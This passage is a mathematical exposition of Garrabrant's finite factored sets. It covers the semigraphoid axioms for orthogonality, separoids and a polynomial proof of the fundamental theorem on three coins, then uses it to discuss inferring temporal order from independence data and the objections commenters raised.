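Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, used a few "simple heuristic properties" of conditional independence as a framework for much of statistics. Suppose a coin with an unknown bias lands heads on two of three flips. Each of the three possible orders then has probability 1/3, whatever the bias. We can therefore call the order independent of the bias given the number of heads, even though the bias is a fixed number with no probabilities attached. Statisticians call this property sufficiency, and Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, treat it with the same rules as ordinary independence. Philosophers were also interested in independence, and Spohn recalls in *On the Properties of Conditional Independence* that he submitted a manuscript on stochastic and causal independence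 in 1978.

*Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) credits Dawid with first proposing the four rules. Pearl and Azaria Paz later introduced the word "graphoid" for a system that also obeys a fifth rule, intersection, because separation in graphs obeys all five. Pearl and Thomas Verma called a system with only the first four a semi-graphoid. Pearl and Paz had conjectured that every general law of conditional independence follows from these four, but Milan Studený refuted this. So any notion of independence should satisfy the four axioms, but they don't define independence.

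### Five rules for partitions

Write X ⊥ Y | Z for "X is orthogonal to Y given Z". Pearl's axioms are about disjoint sets of variables. Garrabrant restates them for partitions, with the common refinement in place of the union of two sets:

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X ⊥ Y given Z | Y ⊥ X given Z |
| Decomposition | X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) given Z | X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ W given Z |
| Weak union | X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) given Z | X ⊥ Y given Z ∨ W |
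| Contraction | X ⊥ Y given Z, and X ⊥ W given Z ∨ Y | X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) given Z |
| Composition | X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ W given Z | X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) given Z |

Read "⊥" as "has nothing to do with", and suppose that we already know Z.

- Symmetry: if X has nothing to do with Y, then Y has nothing to do with X.
- Decomposition: if X has nothing to do with Y and W together, it has nothing to do with either of them.
- Weak union: in that case, learning W doesn't create a connection between X and Y.
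- Contraction: if X has nothing to do with Y, and has nothing to do with W once we know Y, then it has nothing to do with the two together.
- Composition: if X has nothing to do with Y and nothing to do with W, it has nothing to do with the two together.

In the example with Alice's height, the height and Bob's reading have the joint history {height, Bob's error}, so Charlie's error is orthogonal to the pair. By weak union, Charlie's error is also orthogonal to the height given Bob's reading.

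Bob's error is also orthogonal to the height, but not given that Bob reads 171. Pearl and colleagues describe weak union and contraction as the idea that learning an irrelevant fact leaves all other relations of relevance unchanged. Weak union doesn't apply here because Bob's reading, though orthogonal to Charlie's error, is not orthogonal to his own.

For probabilities, if the events have positive probability, the two assumptions of contraction give P(x|y, w, z) = P(x|y, z) = P(x|z), so y and w together give no information about x once we know z.

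For orthogonality, symmetry is immediate, since the definition treats X and Y alike. Decomposition and composition follow from the union law for conditional histories, which gives

h(Y ∨ W|z) = h(Y|z) ∪ h(W|z)

for every part z of Z. The history of X given z is disjoint from this union exactly when it is disjoint from both sets. One direction of that statement is decomposition, and the other is composition.

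### Learning something irrelevant

Weak union and contraction change what we condition on, so they need two lemmas about how histories respond.

Three coins, X₁, X₂ and X₃, are flipped, and the first two match. Writing 0 for tails, the possible outcomes are E = {000, 001, 110, 111}. Given E, the first flip has the history {X₁, X₂} and the third has the history {X₃}. If we then learn that the third flip is tails, 000 and 110 remain. The first two coins must still match, so the history of the first flip is still {X₁, X₂}. If we instead learn that the second flip is tails, 000 and 001 remain. The first flip can't vary between these outcomes, so its history is empty.

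**Lemma 1.** If h(X|E) and h(Y|E) have no factor in common, then h(X|E∩y) = h(X|E) for every part y of Y that meets E.

In the example, the lemma applies to the first and third flips, but not to the first and second, whose histories given E are identical.

To prove it, let C = h(X|E) and D = h(Y|E). Take two outcomes s and t in E∩y, and mix them by taking the factors in C from s and the others from t. Since C generates X given E, the mixture is in E and has the same value of X as s. It also agrees with t on D, so it has the same value of Y as t and is in y. Therefore C generates X given E∩y, and learning y can't add factors to the history of X.

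It can't remove any either. Let K = h(X|E∩y), which we now know is a subset of C, and take any s and t in E.

1. Replace the values of s and t on D with those of some outcome in E∩y. This moves both outcomes into E∩y without changing their values of X, which depend only on C.
2. Mix the two new outcomes along K. The result is in E∩y and has the same value of X as s.
3. Restore the values that t originally had on D. The result stays in E and keeps its value of X.

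The final outcome agrees with s on K and with t elsewhere, so K generates X given E. Since C is the smallest set that does so, K = C.

### Building a joint history in stages

With two coins, let X be the first flip and let Y record whether both are heads. The union law gives h(X ∨ Y) = h(X) ∪ h(Y), which contains both flips. We can also find this history by learning X first. The history of Y is then empty after tails and contains only the second flip after heads. Adding the history of X, which contains only the first flip, again gives both flips.

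**Lemma 2.** The history h(X ∨ Y|E) is the union of h(X|E) and the sets h(Y|E∩x), for all parts x of X that meet E.

Learning X can remove a factor from the history of Y, as the example shows, but adding h(X|E) puts it back.

Any set that generates X ∨ Y given E also generates X given E. It also generates Y given each E∩x, because mixing two outcomes of E∩x along the set preserves the first outcome's values of both X and Y. So the joint history contains every set in the union.

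For the other direction, let K be the union, and take s and t in E. We have to show that copying the values of s on K into t gives an outcome in E with the same values of X and Y as s. We copy them in stages because it isn't obvious that copying them all at once gives an outcome in E. Let C = h(X|E) and C_x = h(Y|E∩x).

1. For each part x that doesn't contain s, choose an outcome r in E∩x. Give both s and the outcome we are building the values of r on C, which moves them into x. There we can safely copy the factors in C_x from the moved version of s.
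2. Copy the values of s itself on C. This replaces everything borrowed from the outcomes r, and the result is in the same part of X as s.
3. Copy the factors in C_x for the part x that contains s. The result stays in that part and now has the same value of Y as s.

We have copied exactly the factors in K, so K generates X ∨ Y given E. Garrabrant uses this argument to prove the case where X has two parts, and derives the other cases from it.

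### Weak union and contraction

For weak union, suppose X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z, and let z and w be overlapping parts of Z and W. By decomposition, the histories of X and W given z are disjoint, so Lemma 1 gives h(X|z∩w) = h(X|z). By Lemma 2, with W learned first, h(Y|z∩w) is a subset of h(Y ∨ W|z), which is disjoint from h(X|z). So X and Y have disjoint histories given z∩w. Every part of Z ∨ W has this form, so X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W).

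For contraction, suppose that X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), and choose a part z. By Lemma 2, h(Y ∨ W|z) is the union of h(Y|z) and the sets h(W|y∩z). The first is disjoint from h(X|z) by assumption. Each of the others is disjoint from h(X|y∩z), which equals h(X|z) by Lemma 1. So h(X|z) is disjoint from h(Y ∨ W|z).

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the first four rules by a shorter route. Probabilistic independence satisfies these rules under every distribution, so orthogonality must satisfy them too, by the theorem in the next section. This argument doesn't work for composition, which they prove from histories.

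### Four equally likely outcomes

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has three partitions into pairs (level, parity and position). If each number has probability 1/4, each part has probability 1/2. Two parts from different partitions share exactly one number, so their intersection has probability 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2. Any two of the partitions are therefore independent.

Level and parity together determine the number, and therefore its position. The number is outer with probability 1/2, and it is both low and even with probability 1/4. If position were independent of level and parity together, the number would be outer, low and even with probability 1/8. The actual probability is 1/4, because the only low even number is 0, which is outer. Position is independent of level and of parity separately, but not of the two together, so composition fails. By the same calculation, level is not independent of parity and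 position together, and parity is not independent of level and position together.

Orthogonality obeys composition under each of the four factorizations because no partition is ever orthogonal to both of the others:

| Factors | Orthogonal pairs | Independent but not orthogonal |
|---|---|---|
| level, parity | level and parity | the two pairs with position |
| level, position | level and position | the two pairs with parity |
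| parity, position | parity and position | the two pairs with level |
| discrete partition | none | all three pairs |

At most one of the three independences can come from the factors, even in a larger factored set with extra factors behind the four outcomes. If position were orthogonal to both level and parity, composition would make it orthogonal to their common refinement. That refinement determines position, so position would be orthogonal to itself and therefore constant, which it is not.

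The usual reply is that the other two are coincidences. Suppose that the digits are separate coin flips and the first is 0 with probability 0.51, while the second is fair. Given that the number is even, it is outer with probability 0.51, and given that it is odd, with probability 0.49, so position and parity are no longer independent. (Garrabrant and colleagues use the same 51% coin but say that it breaks the independence of position and level. That independence survives, because a low number is outer exactly when the second flip is 0, and a high number exactly when it is 1, and both have probability 1/2.)

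Their other example is harder to dismiss as a coincidence. It combines a message written in bits with a string of fair random bits, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The message is independent of the random string and of the combined string, but anyone who has both strings can work out the message. This is a one-time pad, and cryptographers make the random bits fair so that nobody can learn anything about the message from the combined string alone. With the message and the random bits as factors, the message is orthogonal to the random string but not to the combined string. This correctly reflects that the combined string is computed partly from the message, but it misses the independence that makes the code secure.

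Garrabrant and his colleagues had developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, and he hoped to use such probabilities to infer which logical facts come before others. He calls the uniform distribution on four elements "one major obstacle" to this. Suppose someone has no evidence about two sentences and gives each of the four combinations of true and false probability 1/4. The first sentence, the second, and the claim that they have the same truth value are then pairwise independent. Garrabrant expects distributions like this to turn up often, at least approximately, and doesn't know how to infer an order from them.

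The probabilities alone can't determine which grid to use here, because renaming the outcomes can swap the grids without changing the distribution. This matters less for real coins, since a small bias in each coin would identify the right grid. With logical sentences, there may be nothing like a coin to inspect. Causal graphs don't avoid this problem either, because d-separation also obeys composition.

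### Why intersection should fail

The fifth graphoid axiom, intersection, is the one on which orthogonality and d-separation disagree:

If X ⊥ Y | (Z ∨ W) and X ⊥ W | (Z ∨ Y), then X ⊥ (Y ∨ W) | Z.

In words, if Y is useless for learning about X once we know W, and W is useless once we know Y, then both were useless from the start. This comparison follows Garrabrant and colleagues:

| Rule | Probabilistic independence | d-separation | Orthogonality |
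|---|---|---|---|
| the four semigraphoid axioms | yes | yes | yes |
| composition | no | yes | yes |
| intersection | no | yes | no |

Let Y and W be two thermometers that always agree, and let X be whether the heating is on. Once we have read one thermometer, reading the other adds no information about X, so both assumptions of the axiom hold with nothing else known. But the axiom's conclusion fails, because we can still learn about the heating by reading the thermometers.

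Y and W are the same partition, but requiring them to differ, as Garrabrant and colleagues do when they state the axiom, doesn't save it. On the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, let X and Y both be level and W be the number itself. Given the number, Y is constant, and given the level, X is constant, so both assumptions hold under every factorization. The conclusion would make level orthogonal to the number that determines it, which is false. The mean-plus-noise example breaks the axiom in the same way.

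Without a restriction, the intersection axiom would make any theory of independence between partitions trivial, because every partition would be independent of every other and of itself. Every X is independent of Y given Y, since nothing about Y remains to be learned. If we put W = Y and leave Z constant, both assumptions of the axiom reduce to this fact, and the conclusion is that X is independent of Y.

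Probabilistic independence does obey intersection when every combination of values of the variables has positive probability. But if one variable is a function of another, some combinations are impossible, such as a number being both 0 and high. A theory that includes functions of variables has to give up either combinations with zero probability or the axiom, and Garrabrant and colleagues want to keep those combinations.

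### Orthogonal to itself

A variable is orthogonal to itself only if it is constant. With conditioning, this becomes more useful:

**X ⊥ X | Y exactly when Y determines X.**

X ⊥ X | Y means that h(X|y) is disjoint from itself, and therefore empty, for every part y of Y. Since h(X|y) is empty exactly when X is constant on y, X ⊥ X | Y holds exactly when X is constant on every part of Y, that is, when X ≤ Y.

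On {0, 1, 2, 3}, level is orthogonal to itself given the number but not given parity, since an even number can be low or high. The list of conditional orthogonalities is therefore enough to determine which variables are functions of which others. The unconditional orthogonalities in the list also determine the order in time.

Probabilistic independence has nearly the same property. If X is independent of itself given Y, then P(x|y) = P(x|y)², so P(x|y) is 0 or 1. Y then determines X, except perhaps on outcomes of probability zero.

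Garrabrant and colleagues take the set {0, 1, 2} with a single factor, and let one variable be the number and the other be whether it is greater than 0. The second variable is orthogonal to itself given the first, because the first determines it. No causal graph with these two variables as nodes can show this. In a graph, the path from a node to itself has no arrows and no other nodes, so only conditioning on that node can block it.

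### Separoids

Garrabrant didn't develop the connection with semigraphoids beyond noting that his version doesn't require disjoint sets of variables. Dawid's *Separoids* (2001) had already given axioms that fit this case. A separoid is a three-place relation on an ordered collection in which any two elements have a join, the smallest element above both. For partitions, with finer ones counted as larger, the join is the common refinement. *Information and Set Algebras* (2018) uses such a collection to model a system of questions.

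Constantinou and Dawid list five axioms for a separoid. Four are symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction, with "W is a function of Y" in place of "W is a subset of Y". The other is X ⊥ Y | Y, which has no counterpart for disjoint sets because Y appears twice. Conditional orthogonality satisfies this axiom too, because Y has an empty history given its own value, and is therefore a separoid.

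The extra axiom allows purely mechanical proofs about variables that determine one another. For example, suppose X ⊥ X | Y, and let W be any variable.

1. By the extra axiom, W ⊥ (X ∨ Y) | (X ∨ Y).
2. By decomposition and symmetry, X ⊥ W | (X ∨ Y).
3. By contraction with X ⊥ X | Y, X ⊥ (X ∨ W) | Y.
4. By decomposition, X ⊥ W | Y.

So a variable that is orthogonal to itself given Y is orthogonal to everything given Y, and the proof never mentions histories.

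Constantinou and Dawid's second example of a separoid, variation independence, uses no probabilities. X and Y are variation independent given Z if, once Z is fixed, every possible value of X can occur with every possible value of Y. On {0, 1, 2, 3}, position is variation independent of level and of parity, but not of the two together. Composition therefore fails here too, even without assuming that the outcomes are equally likely. Orthogonality satisfies composition because it depends on the factors and not only on which combinations are possible.

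A strong separoid obeys one more axiom, which is similar to intersection but less prone to fail. Let Z ∧ W be the finest partition that is coarser than both Z and W, so it contains the information that Z and W each determine on their own. If Z and W are both functions of Y, and both X ⊥ Y | Z and X ⊥ Y | W hold, the axiom requires X ⊥ Y | (Z ∧ W).

Probabilistic independence satisfies this axiom on a finite set where every outcome has positive probability, but can violate it when some outcomes have probability zero. Under the two assumptions, P(x|y) is the same for all parts y inside any one part of Z or any one part of W. Overlapping parts of Z and W link together to form the parts of Z ∧ W, so P(x|y) is also constant on each of those. Orthogonality satisfies the axiom too, because it is equivalent to independence under all distributions on the factored set, and checking the strictly positive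 ones is enough.

For the two thermometers, Z ∧ W is the temperature they both show. The axiom implies only that the heating is orthogonal to the readings given that temperature, which is true. Intersection fails because it discards the information the two thermometers share.

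## The fundamental theorem worked out for three coins

Several earlier arguments relied on the equivalence between orthogonality and independence under every distribution that fits the factors. Garrabrant calls this the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets. His proof represents events as polynomials, and three coins are enough to show each step.

The three coins a, b and c each show 0 or 1. The coins are the factors, and the set S contains the eight outcomes from 000 to 111. A distribution on this factored set is a probability distribution on S under which the factors are independent, so the probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities of its three values. For example, if a, b and c are 0 with probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, then 000 has probability 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084.

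Three biases determine such a distribution, while an arbitrary distribution on eight outcomes takes seven numbers to specify. The definition excludes, for example, the distribution in which 000 and 111 each have probability 1/2, so the coins always agree. Each coin is 0 half the time, so the product for 000 would be 1/8 rather than 1/2.

The theorem is:

**X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if they are independent given Z under every distribution on the factored set.**

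Independence here means that P(x∩z)P(y∩z) = P(x∩y∩z)P(z) for all parts x, y and z. Garrabrant and colleagues call the step from orthogonality to independence soundness and the converse completeness. The two halves of the theorem on d-separation, which they derive as a special case, have the same names.

### The polynomial of an event

To study all the biases at once, we replace the numbers with letters. Let a₀ stand for the probability that a is 0, a₁ for the probability that a is 1, and so on. Each part of each factor has its own letter, and since two factors never share a part, each letter belongs to only one factor. An outcome corresponds to the product of its letters, so 011 becomes a₀b₁c₁. The characteristic polynomial of an event E, written Q(E), is the sum of these products over all the outcomes in E.

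If a and b match, then E = {000, 001, 110, 111}, and

Q(E) = a₀b₀c₀ + a₀b₀c₁ + a₁b₁c₀ + a₁b₁c₁ = (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)(c₀ + c₁).

With the biases above, this is (0.42 + 0.12) × 1 = 0.54, the probability that a and b match. Substituting the probabilities into Q(E) gives P(E) for every event E exactly when P is a distribution on the factored set.

We don't replace c₀ + c₁ with 1 in the polynomial, because then the third coin would disappear. Setting every letter to 1 gives the size of the event, here 2 × 2 = 4. Doing this in the factored polynomial therefore gives the earlier test for blocks, which checks whether the numbers of combinations multiply to |E|.

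Here are the polynomials of a few events:

| Event | Polynomial | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| any outcome | (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁)(c₀ + c₁) | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| a is 0 | a₀(b₀ + b₁)(c₀ + c₁) | {a}, {b}, {c} |
| a and b match | (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)(c₀ + c₁) | {a, b}, {c} |
| a and b are not both 1 | (a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀)(c₀ + c₁) | {a, b}, {c} |
| even number of 1s | a₀b₀c₀ + a₀b₁c₁ + a₁b₀c₁ + a₁b₁c₀ | {a, b, c} |

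In each row, the polynomial has one irreducible factor for each block, where irreducible means that it can't be factored any further. (The word "factor" now has two meanings. A factor of S is a coin, and a factor of a polynomial is something that divides it.)

To see why this always happens, suppose Q(E) = pq, where p and q are nonconstant polynomials. Every letter in Q(E) has exponent 1, so no letter can occur in both p and q. The letters of one coin can't be divided between p and q either. If p contained c₀ and q contained c₁, their product would have a term with both, but no outcome has two values for the same coin.

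So p contains the letters of one group of coins and q the letters of the others. Their product pairs every term of p with every term of q, so every combination of values for one group that occurs in E occurs with every such combination for the other. This is the second condition in the definition of conditional history. The polynomial therefore factors exactly where the event splits, and its irreducible factors correspond to the blocks. For example, a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ can't be factored into a polynomial in a and a polynomial in b, because their product would also contain a₀b₁ and a₁b₀.

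### Checking two pairs of coins

Given that a and b match, a and c are orthogonal, while a and b are not. These are the polynomials and probabilities we need to test both pairs, with all of the events inside E:

| Event | Polynomial | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| E | (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)(c₀ + c₁) | 0.54 |
| a is 0 | a₀b₀(c₀ + c₁) | 0.42 |
| b is 0 | a₀b₀(c₀ + c₁) | 0.42 |
| c is 0 | (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)c₀ | 0.108 |
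| a and b are 0 | a₀b₀(c₀ + c₁) | 0.42 |
| a and c are 0 | a₀b₀c₀ | 0.084 |

For a and c, the polynomial for "a is 0" times the polynomial for "c is 0" is

a₀b₀(c₀ + c₁) · (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)c₀.

The polynomial for "a and c are 0" times Q(E) is

a₀b₀c₀ · (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)(c₀ + c₁).

These are the same four pieces in a different order, so the two products are equal whatever the biases. In this example, 0.42 × 0.108 and 0.084 × 0.54 both equal 0.04536. The other three combinations of values for a and c work the same way.

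For a and b, the corresponding products are a₀²b₀²(c₀ + c₁)² and a₀b₀(a₀b₀ + a₁b₁)(c₀ + c₁)². Subtracting the first from the second leaves

a₀a₁b₀b₁(c₀ + c₁)²,

which is not the zero polynomial. In numbers, 0.42 × 0.42 = 0.1764, but 0.42 × 0.54 = 0.2268. The difference is 0.0504, which is also 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3. It is zero only if one of the first two coins always lands the same way. In that case, matching fixes both coins, and constants are independent of everything.

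### From disjoint histories to independence

The calculation for a and c works for any two orthogonal variables. Suppose X and Y are orthogonal given Z, let z be a part of Z, and let C be the history of X given z. For any event E, let Q_C(E) be the polynomial that uses only the factors in C, with one term for each combination of their values that occurs in E. Let Q_rest(E) be the corresponding polynomial for the remaining factors.

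By the definition of conditional history, z contains every pairing of a C-combination with a combination of the rest, and inside z, X depends only on C. The history of Y given z shares no factor with C, so Y depends only on the rest. All four polynomials therefore split:

- Q(z) = Q_C(z) · Q_rest(z)
- Q(x∩z) = Q_C(x∩z) · Q_rest(z)
- Q(y∩z) = Q_C(z) · Q_rest(y∩z)
- Q(x∩y∩z) = Q_C(x∩z) · Q_rest(y∩z)

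Multiplying the two middle lines gives the same four pieces as multiplying the outer two. So

Q(x∩z) · Q(y∩z) = Q(x∩y∩z) · Q(z),

and substituting the probabilities of any distribution on the factored set gives the rule for independence. For a and c, the set C is {a, b}, and the four pieces are a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, c₀ + c₁, a₀b₀ and c₀.

### From independence to disjoint histories

Now suppose that X and Y are independent given Z under every distribution on the factored set. We have to show that their histories given each part z are disjoint. Let D be the difference between the two sides of the polynomial identity:

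D = Q(x∩y∩z) · Q(z) − Q(x∩z) · Q(y∩z).

**D is zero for all positive values of the letters.** By assumption, D is zero whenever the letters are probabilities. Other positive values can be rescaled to probabilities. Every term of D contains exactly two letters from each factor of S, counting repeats, so dividing all the letters of one factor by t divides D by t². For example, if a₀ = 3, a₁ = 2, b₀ = 7, b₁ = 3, c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 4, dividing the letters of a by 5, those of b by 10 and those of c by 5 gives the biases used above. If D is zero at those biases, it is also zero at the original values.

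**D is the zero polynomial.** A nonzero polynomial in one letter has only finitely many roots, so it can't be zero on a whole interval. Applying this to one letter at a time shows that a polynomial in several letters is zero for all positive values only if all its terms cancel.

Since D is zero, Q(x∩z) · Q(y∩z) equals Q(x∩y∩z) · Q(z), so Q(z) divides Q(x∩z) · Q(y∩z) for every choice of x and y.

**Each block can affect only one of the two variables.** Let K be a block of factors given z, and let p be the irreducible factor of Q(z) that belongs to K. Polynomials factor uniquely, as whole numbers do, so an irreducible polynomial that divides a product of two polynomials must divide one of them. So for every x and y, p divides Q(x∩z) or Q(y∩z). If p failed to divide Q(x∩z) for some x and Q(y∩z) for some y, that x and y would contradict this. Therefore p divides Q(x∩z) for every x, or Q(y∩z)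 for every y.

Suppose it divides Q(x∩z) for every x. Then each part of X inside z pairs every combination of K-values that z allows with every combination of the other factors' values that occurs in that part. Changing the factors in K while staying in z therefore never changes X, so K is not in the history of X given z. In the other case, K is not in the history of Y given z. Conditional histories are unions of blocks, and no block is in both, so the two histories are disjoint.

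The matching coins show how the last step fails for variables that are not orthogonal. The polynomials for "a is 0" and "b is 0" are both a₀b₀(c₀ + c₁). The irreducible factor for {a, b}, which is a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, doesn't divide either polynomial, so it doesn't divide their product. The step works for a and c because a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ divides the polynomials for both values of c.

### A proof that changes one bias at a time

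Garrabrant and colleagues prove completeness in another way, which Matthias Mayer developed. A factor is relevant to X given z if changing its distribution alone can change the probability of some value of X given z. They show that the relevant factors are exactly the history of X given z. This defines the history in terms of probabilities, while the original definition uses only combinations of values.

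With the biases above, the probability that b is 0 given that a and b match is 0.42/0.54 = 7/9. If we replace coin a with one that is 0 with probability 0.3, this probability falls to 0.21/0.42 = 1/2, although we haven't changed coin b. So a is relevant to b given that they match. The probability that c is 0 stays at 0.2.

The main step, which *A Theory of Structural Independence* gives in a form that also covers infinite spaces, compares two distributions P and Q that differ in only one factor. Their average R is also a distribution on the factored set. For example, the average of a coin with bias 0.6 and one with bias 0.3 is a coin with bias 0.45. Given z, R is a weighted average of P and Q, with some weights w and 1 − w. If x and y are independent given z under both P and Q, a short calculation gives

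R(x∩y|z) − R(x|z)R(y|z) = w(1 − w) · (P(x|z) − Q(x|z)) · (P(y|z) − Q(y|z)).

If x and y are also independent under R, the left side is zero, so one of the differences on the right must be zero. The change from P to Q can therefore affect the probability of x or of y, but not both.

One change to a factor might still affect x while a different change to the same factor affects y. But if one change to a factor affects x, then almost every change does, including changes as close as we like to the one that affects y. A sufficiently close change would affect both, which contradicts the formula. So no factor is relevant to both variables.

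### One distribution and every distribution

The theorem doesn't imply that two variables are orthogonal whenever they are independent under one distribution. The earlier example of three bits with an even number of 1s is a case in point, since the first two are not orthogonal given that event but are independent if the bits are fair. For this event, the difference D for "a is 1" and "b is 1" simplifies to

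a₀a₁b₀b₁(c₀² − c₁²).

If c is fair, c₀ = c₁ and the difference is zero, so a and b are independent given an even number of 1s, however biased they are. Whatever a and b show, a fair third coin makes the total even with probability 1/2, so learning that the total is even doesn't change the probabilities of their outcomes. If c is biased at all, a and b are dependent given an even total, unless one of them always lands the same way.

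The three biases are the coordinates of a point in a cube. The exceptional points, where a and b are independent but not orthogonal, form the slice through the middle of the cube where c is fair and the four faces where a or b is certain. These have no volume, so biases picked at random will land on them with probability zero. The same is true in general, because the points where a nonzero polynomial is zero always have measure zero, the equivalent of zero volume in any number of dimensions.

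Garrabrant and colleagues state a consequence that they call strong completeness. If X and Y are independent given Z under all distributions in some open region, however small, then X and Y are orthogonal given Z. For example, checking all biases between 0.49 and 0.51 would be enough, even though checking only fair coins would not.

Eight outcomes have 4,140 partitions, so there are about 71 billion ways to choose X, Y and Z. Whenever X and Y aren't orthogonal given Z, the biases that still make them independent given Z form a set with zero volume. A finite union of such sets also has zero volume, so almost every choice of biases gives exactly the independences that the factors imply. One can therefore test orthogonality by picking the three biases at random and checking for independence with exact arithmetic.

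The theorem also has a version for more than two variables. *A Theory of Structural Independence* shows that if every two variables in a collection are orthogonal given Z, the whole collection is jointly independent given Z under every distribution on the factored set. Probabilistic independence in pairs is a weaker condition, since level, parity and position on four equally likely outcomes are independent in pairs but not jointly.

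### A table that factors in only one way

In practice, a scientist has data from one distribution and wants to infer the factors. Magdalena Wache, a co-author of the 2024 paper, illustrates this with two bits. The outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. Let X be the first bit, Y the second, and V whether they match.

X and Y are dependent. The first bit is 0 with probability 10% and the second with probability 82%, so 00 would have probability 8.2% if they were independent, but it has 1%. Arranging the outcomes by X and V gives a different result:

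| | Match (10%) | Differ (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| **First bit 0 (10%)** | 00: 1% | 01: 9% |
| **First bit 1 (90%)** | 11: 9% | 10: 81% |

Every cell is the product of its row and column percentages, so X and V are independent. Y and V are not independent, because both bits are 0 with probability 1%, and independence would require 82% × 10% = 8.2%. Of the three grids on four outcomes, only the one with X and V as factors fits these probabilities. In that grid, as with the coin flips, the first bit is strictly before the second.

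The trivial factorization also allows this distribution, since it allows all of them. But it has only one factor, so X and V are not orthogonal and their independence would be a coincidence. Wache therefore rejects it and requires a model's orthogonalities to match the independences in the data exactly. In every model that meets this requirement, including models with extra, unobserved factors, X comes strictly before Y. The proof is the first step of the argument about the twelve strings. That step uses only that X and V are orthogonal, that V is not constant, and that any two of X, Y and V determine the third.

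A commenter was not convinced and wrote a short program that chooses the second bit, Y, before the first bit, X. It sets Y to 1 with probability 18%. If Y is 1, it sets X to 1 with probability 1/2, and if Y is 0, it sets X to 1 with probability 81/82. A million runs reproduced Wache's table, up to random noise. In this program, the second bit influences the first, which is the opposite of what the theory infers.

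Wache agreed that Y causes X in the program, but replied that the result depends on its exact numbers. Changing 81/82 to 80/82 raises the probability of 00 to 2% and lowers that of 10 to 80%. The first bit is now 0 with probability 11%, and the bits match with probability 11%. If X and V were still independent, 00 would have probability 1.21%, not 2%. With the program's other two numbers fixed, only 81/82 and 1/82 make X and V independent. But if separate processes set X and V, the two are independent whatever the biases.

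The fundamental theorem makes this reply precise, because the program can also be described with three coins. Coin a sets Y, coin b gives X if Y is 0, and coin c gives X if Y is 1. Both X and V depend on coin a, so they are not orthogonal, and the coin biases that make them independent have measure zero. The commenter accepted this and called the program's independence a fine-tuned coincidence.

### Is the coincidence really unlikely?

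Another commenter pointed out that exact independence has measure zero. A distribution on four outcomes has three free numbers, and the distributions that make X and V independent form a surface with no volume. Someone who thought every distribution equally plausible would never expect to see Wache's table, whichever bit came first. To prefer one explanation, we need to give some probability in advance to the idea that separate processes set X and V. Data that look independent then favour that idea, because the program has to get one extra number right. The evidence grows slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of observations.

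A reader also questioned whether faithfulness holds for V. Some theorems show that it holds with probability one under certain conditions, such as a linear model whose coefficients come from a continuous distribution. The reader argued that these conditions don't hold here, because V is constructed from the two bits for a particular purpose. If we can add any variable we like, we can easily break faithfulness. Suppose X causes both Y and Z, and both are exact copies of X. Then X and Y are independent given Z, although Z doesn't block the arrow from X to Y.

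Wache answered that three copies of one variable are really one node, whereas no two of X, Y and V carry the same information. She conceded that the conditions of the theorem on linear models don't hold in her example and that she wasn't completely sure. The reader was still unconvinced and later said that somebody needed to show faithfulness is a reasonable assumption in this case.

The fundamental theorem resolves part of this doubt. It covers every variable on S, however artificial, and there are only finitely many of them. If the factors are fixed and their biases are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one, constructing V afterwards doesn't create an independence that isn't an orthogonality. The copies don't change this, since they are all the same partition.

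But the theorem can't show that the biases arose in this way. People choose exact probabilities when they make fair coins or one-time pads, and a symmetry in nature could also produce them. With real data, one can observe only approximate independence, and the more variables one constructs, the more likely some pair is to look independent by chance. Wache's inference therefore depends on the assumption that nothing tuned the probabilities, which is a reasonable default but can't be verified from the table.

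Wache had also defended her conclusion with causal graphs, at first assuming that any third variable would be a function of the two bits. A reader objected that a fire could cause both smoke and screams without being a function of them. She revised her argument to say that, because the two bits determine V, a hidden variable that blocks every connection between V and the bits must also determine V by itself. The hidden variable then adds nothing that V doesn't already provide.

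Once we accept a list of independences as orthogonalities, what follows about time is a purely mathematical question. Garrabrant had left open whether this kind of inference is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always settle it. In his bachelor's thesis, which *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* introduces, Mayer proved that it is.

### What changes for infinite sets

The proof uses finiteness in several places. Histories are guaranteed to exist only if there are finitely many factors. With a finite set of outcomes, each event's polynomial has finitely many terms, so unique factorization applies. One can also condition on one part of Z at a time.

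The set of all subsets of the natural numbers shows that the difficulty isn't only in the proof. Each number n has one factor, which records whether n belongs to the subset. Let X be whether the subset is finite. This restates the earlier question about an infinite string of bits, so X has no smallest generating set.

If each number belongs to the subset with probability 1/2, the subset is infinite with probability one. If each n ≥ 1 belongs with probability 1/2ⁿ, the expected number of members is 1, so the subset is finite with probability one. By Kolmogorov's zero–one law, X takes a single value with probability one under every distribution on this factored set, so X is always independent of itself. If the fundamental theorem held here unchanged, X would be orthogonal to itself. But in the finite theory only constants are orthogonal to themselves, and X is not constant, so at least one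 of these two results has to change.

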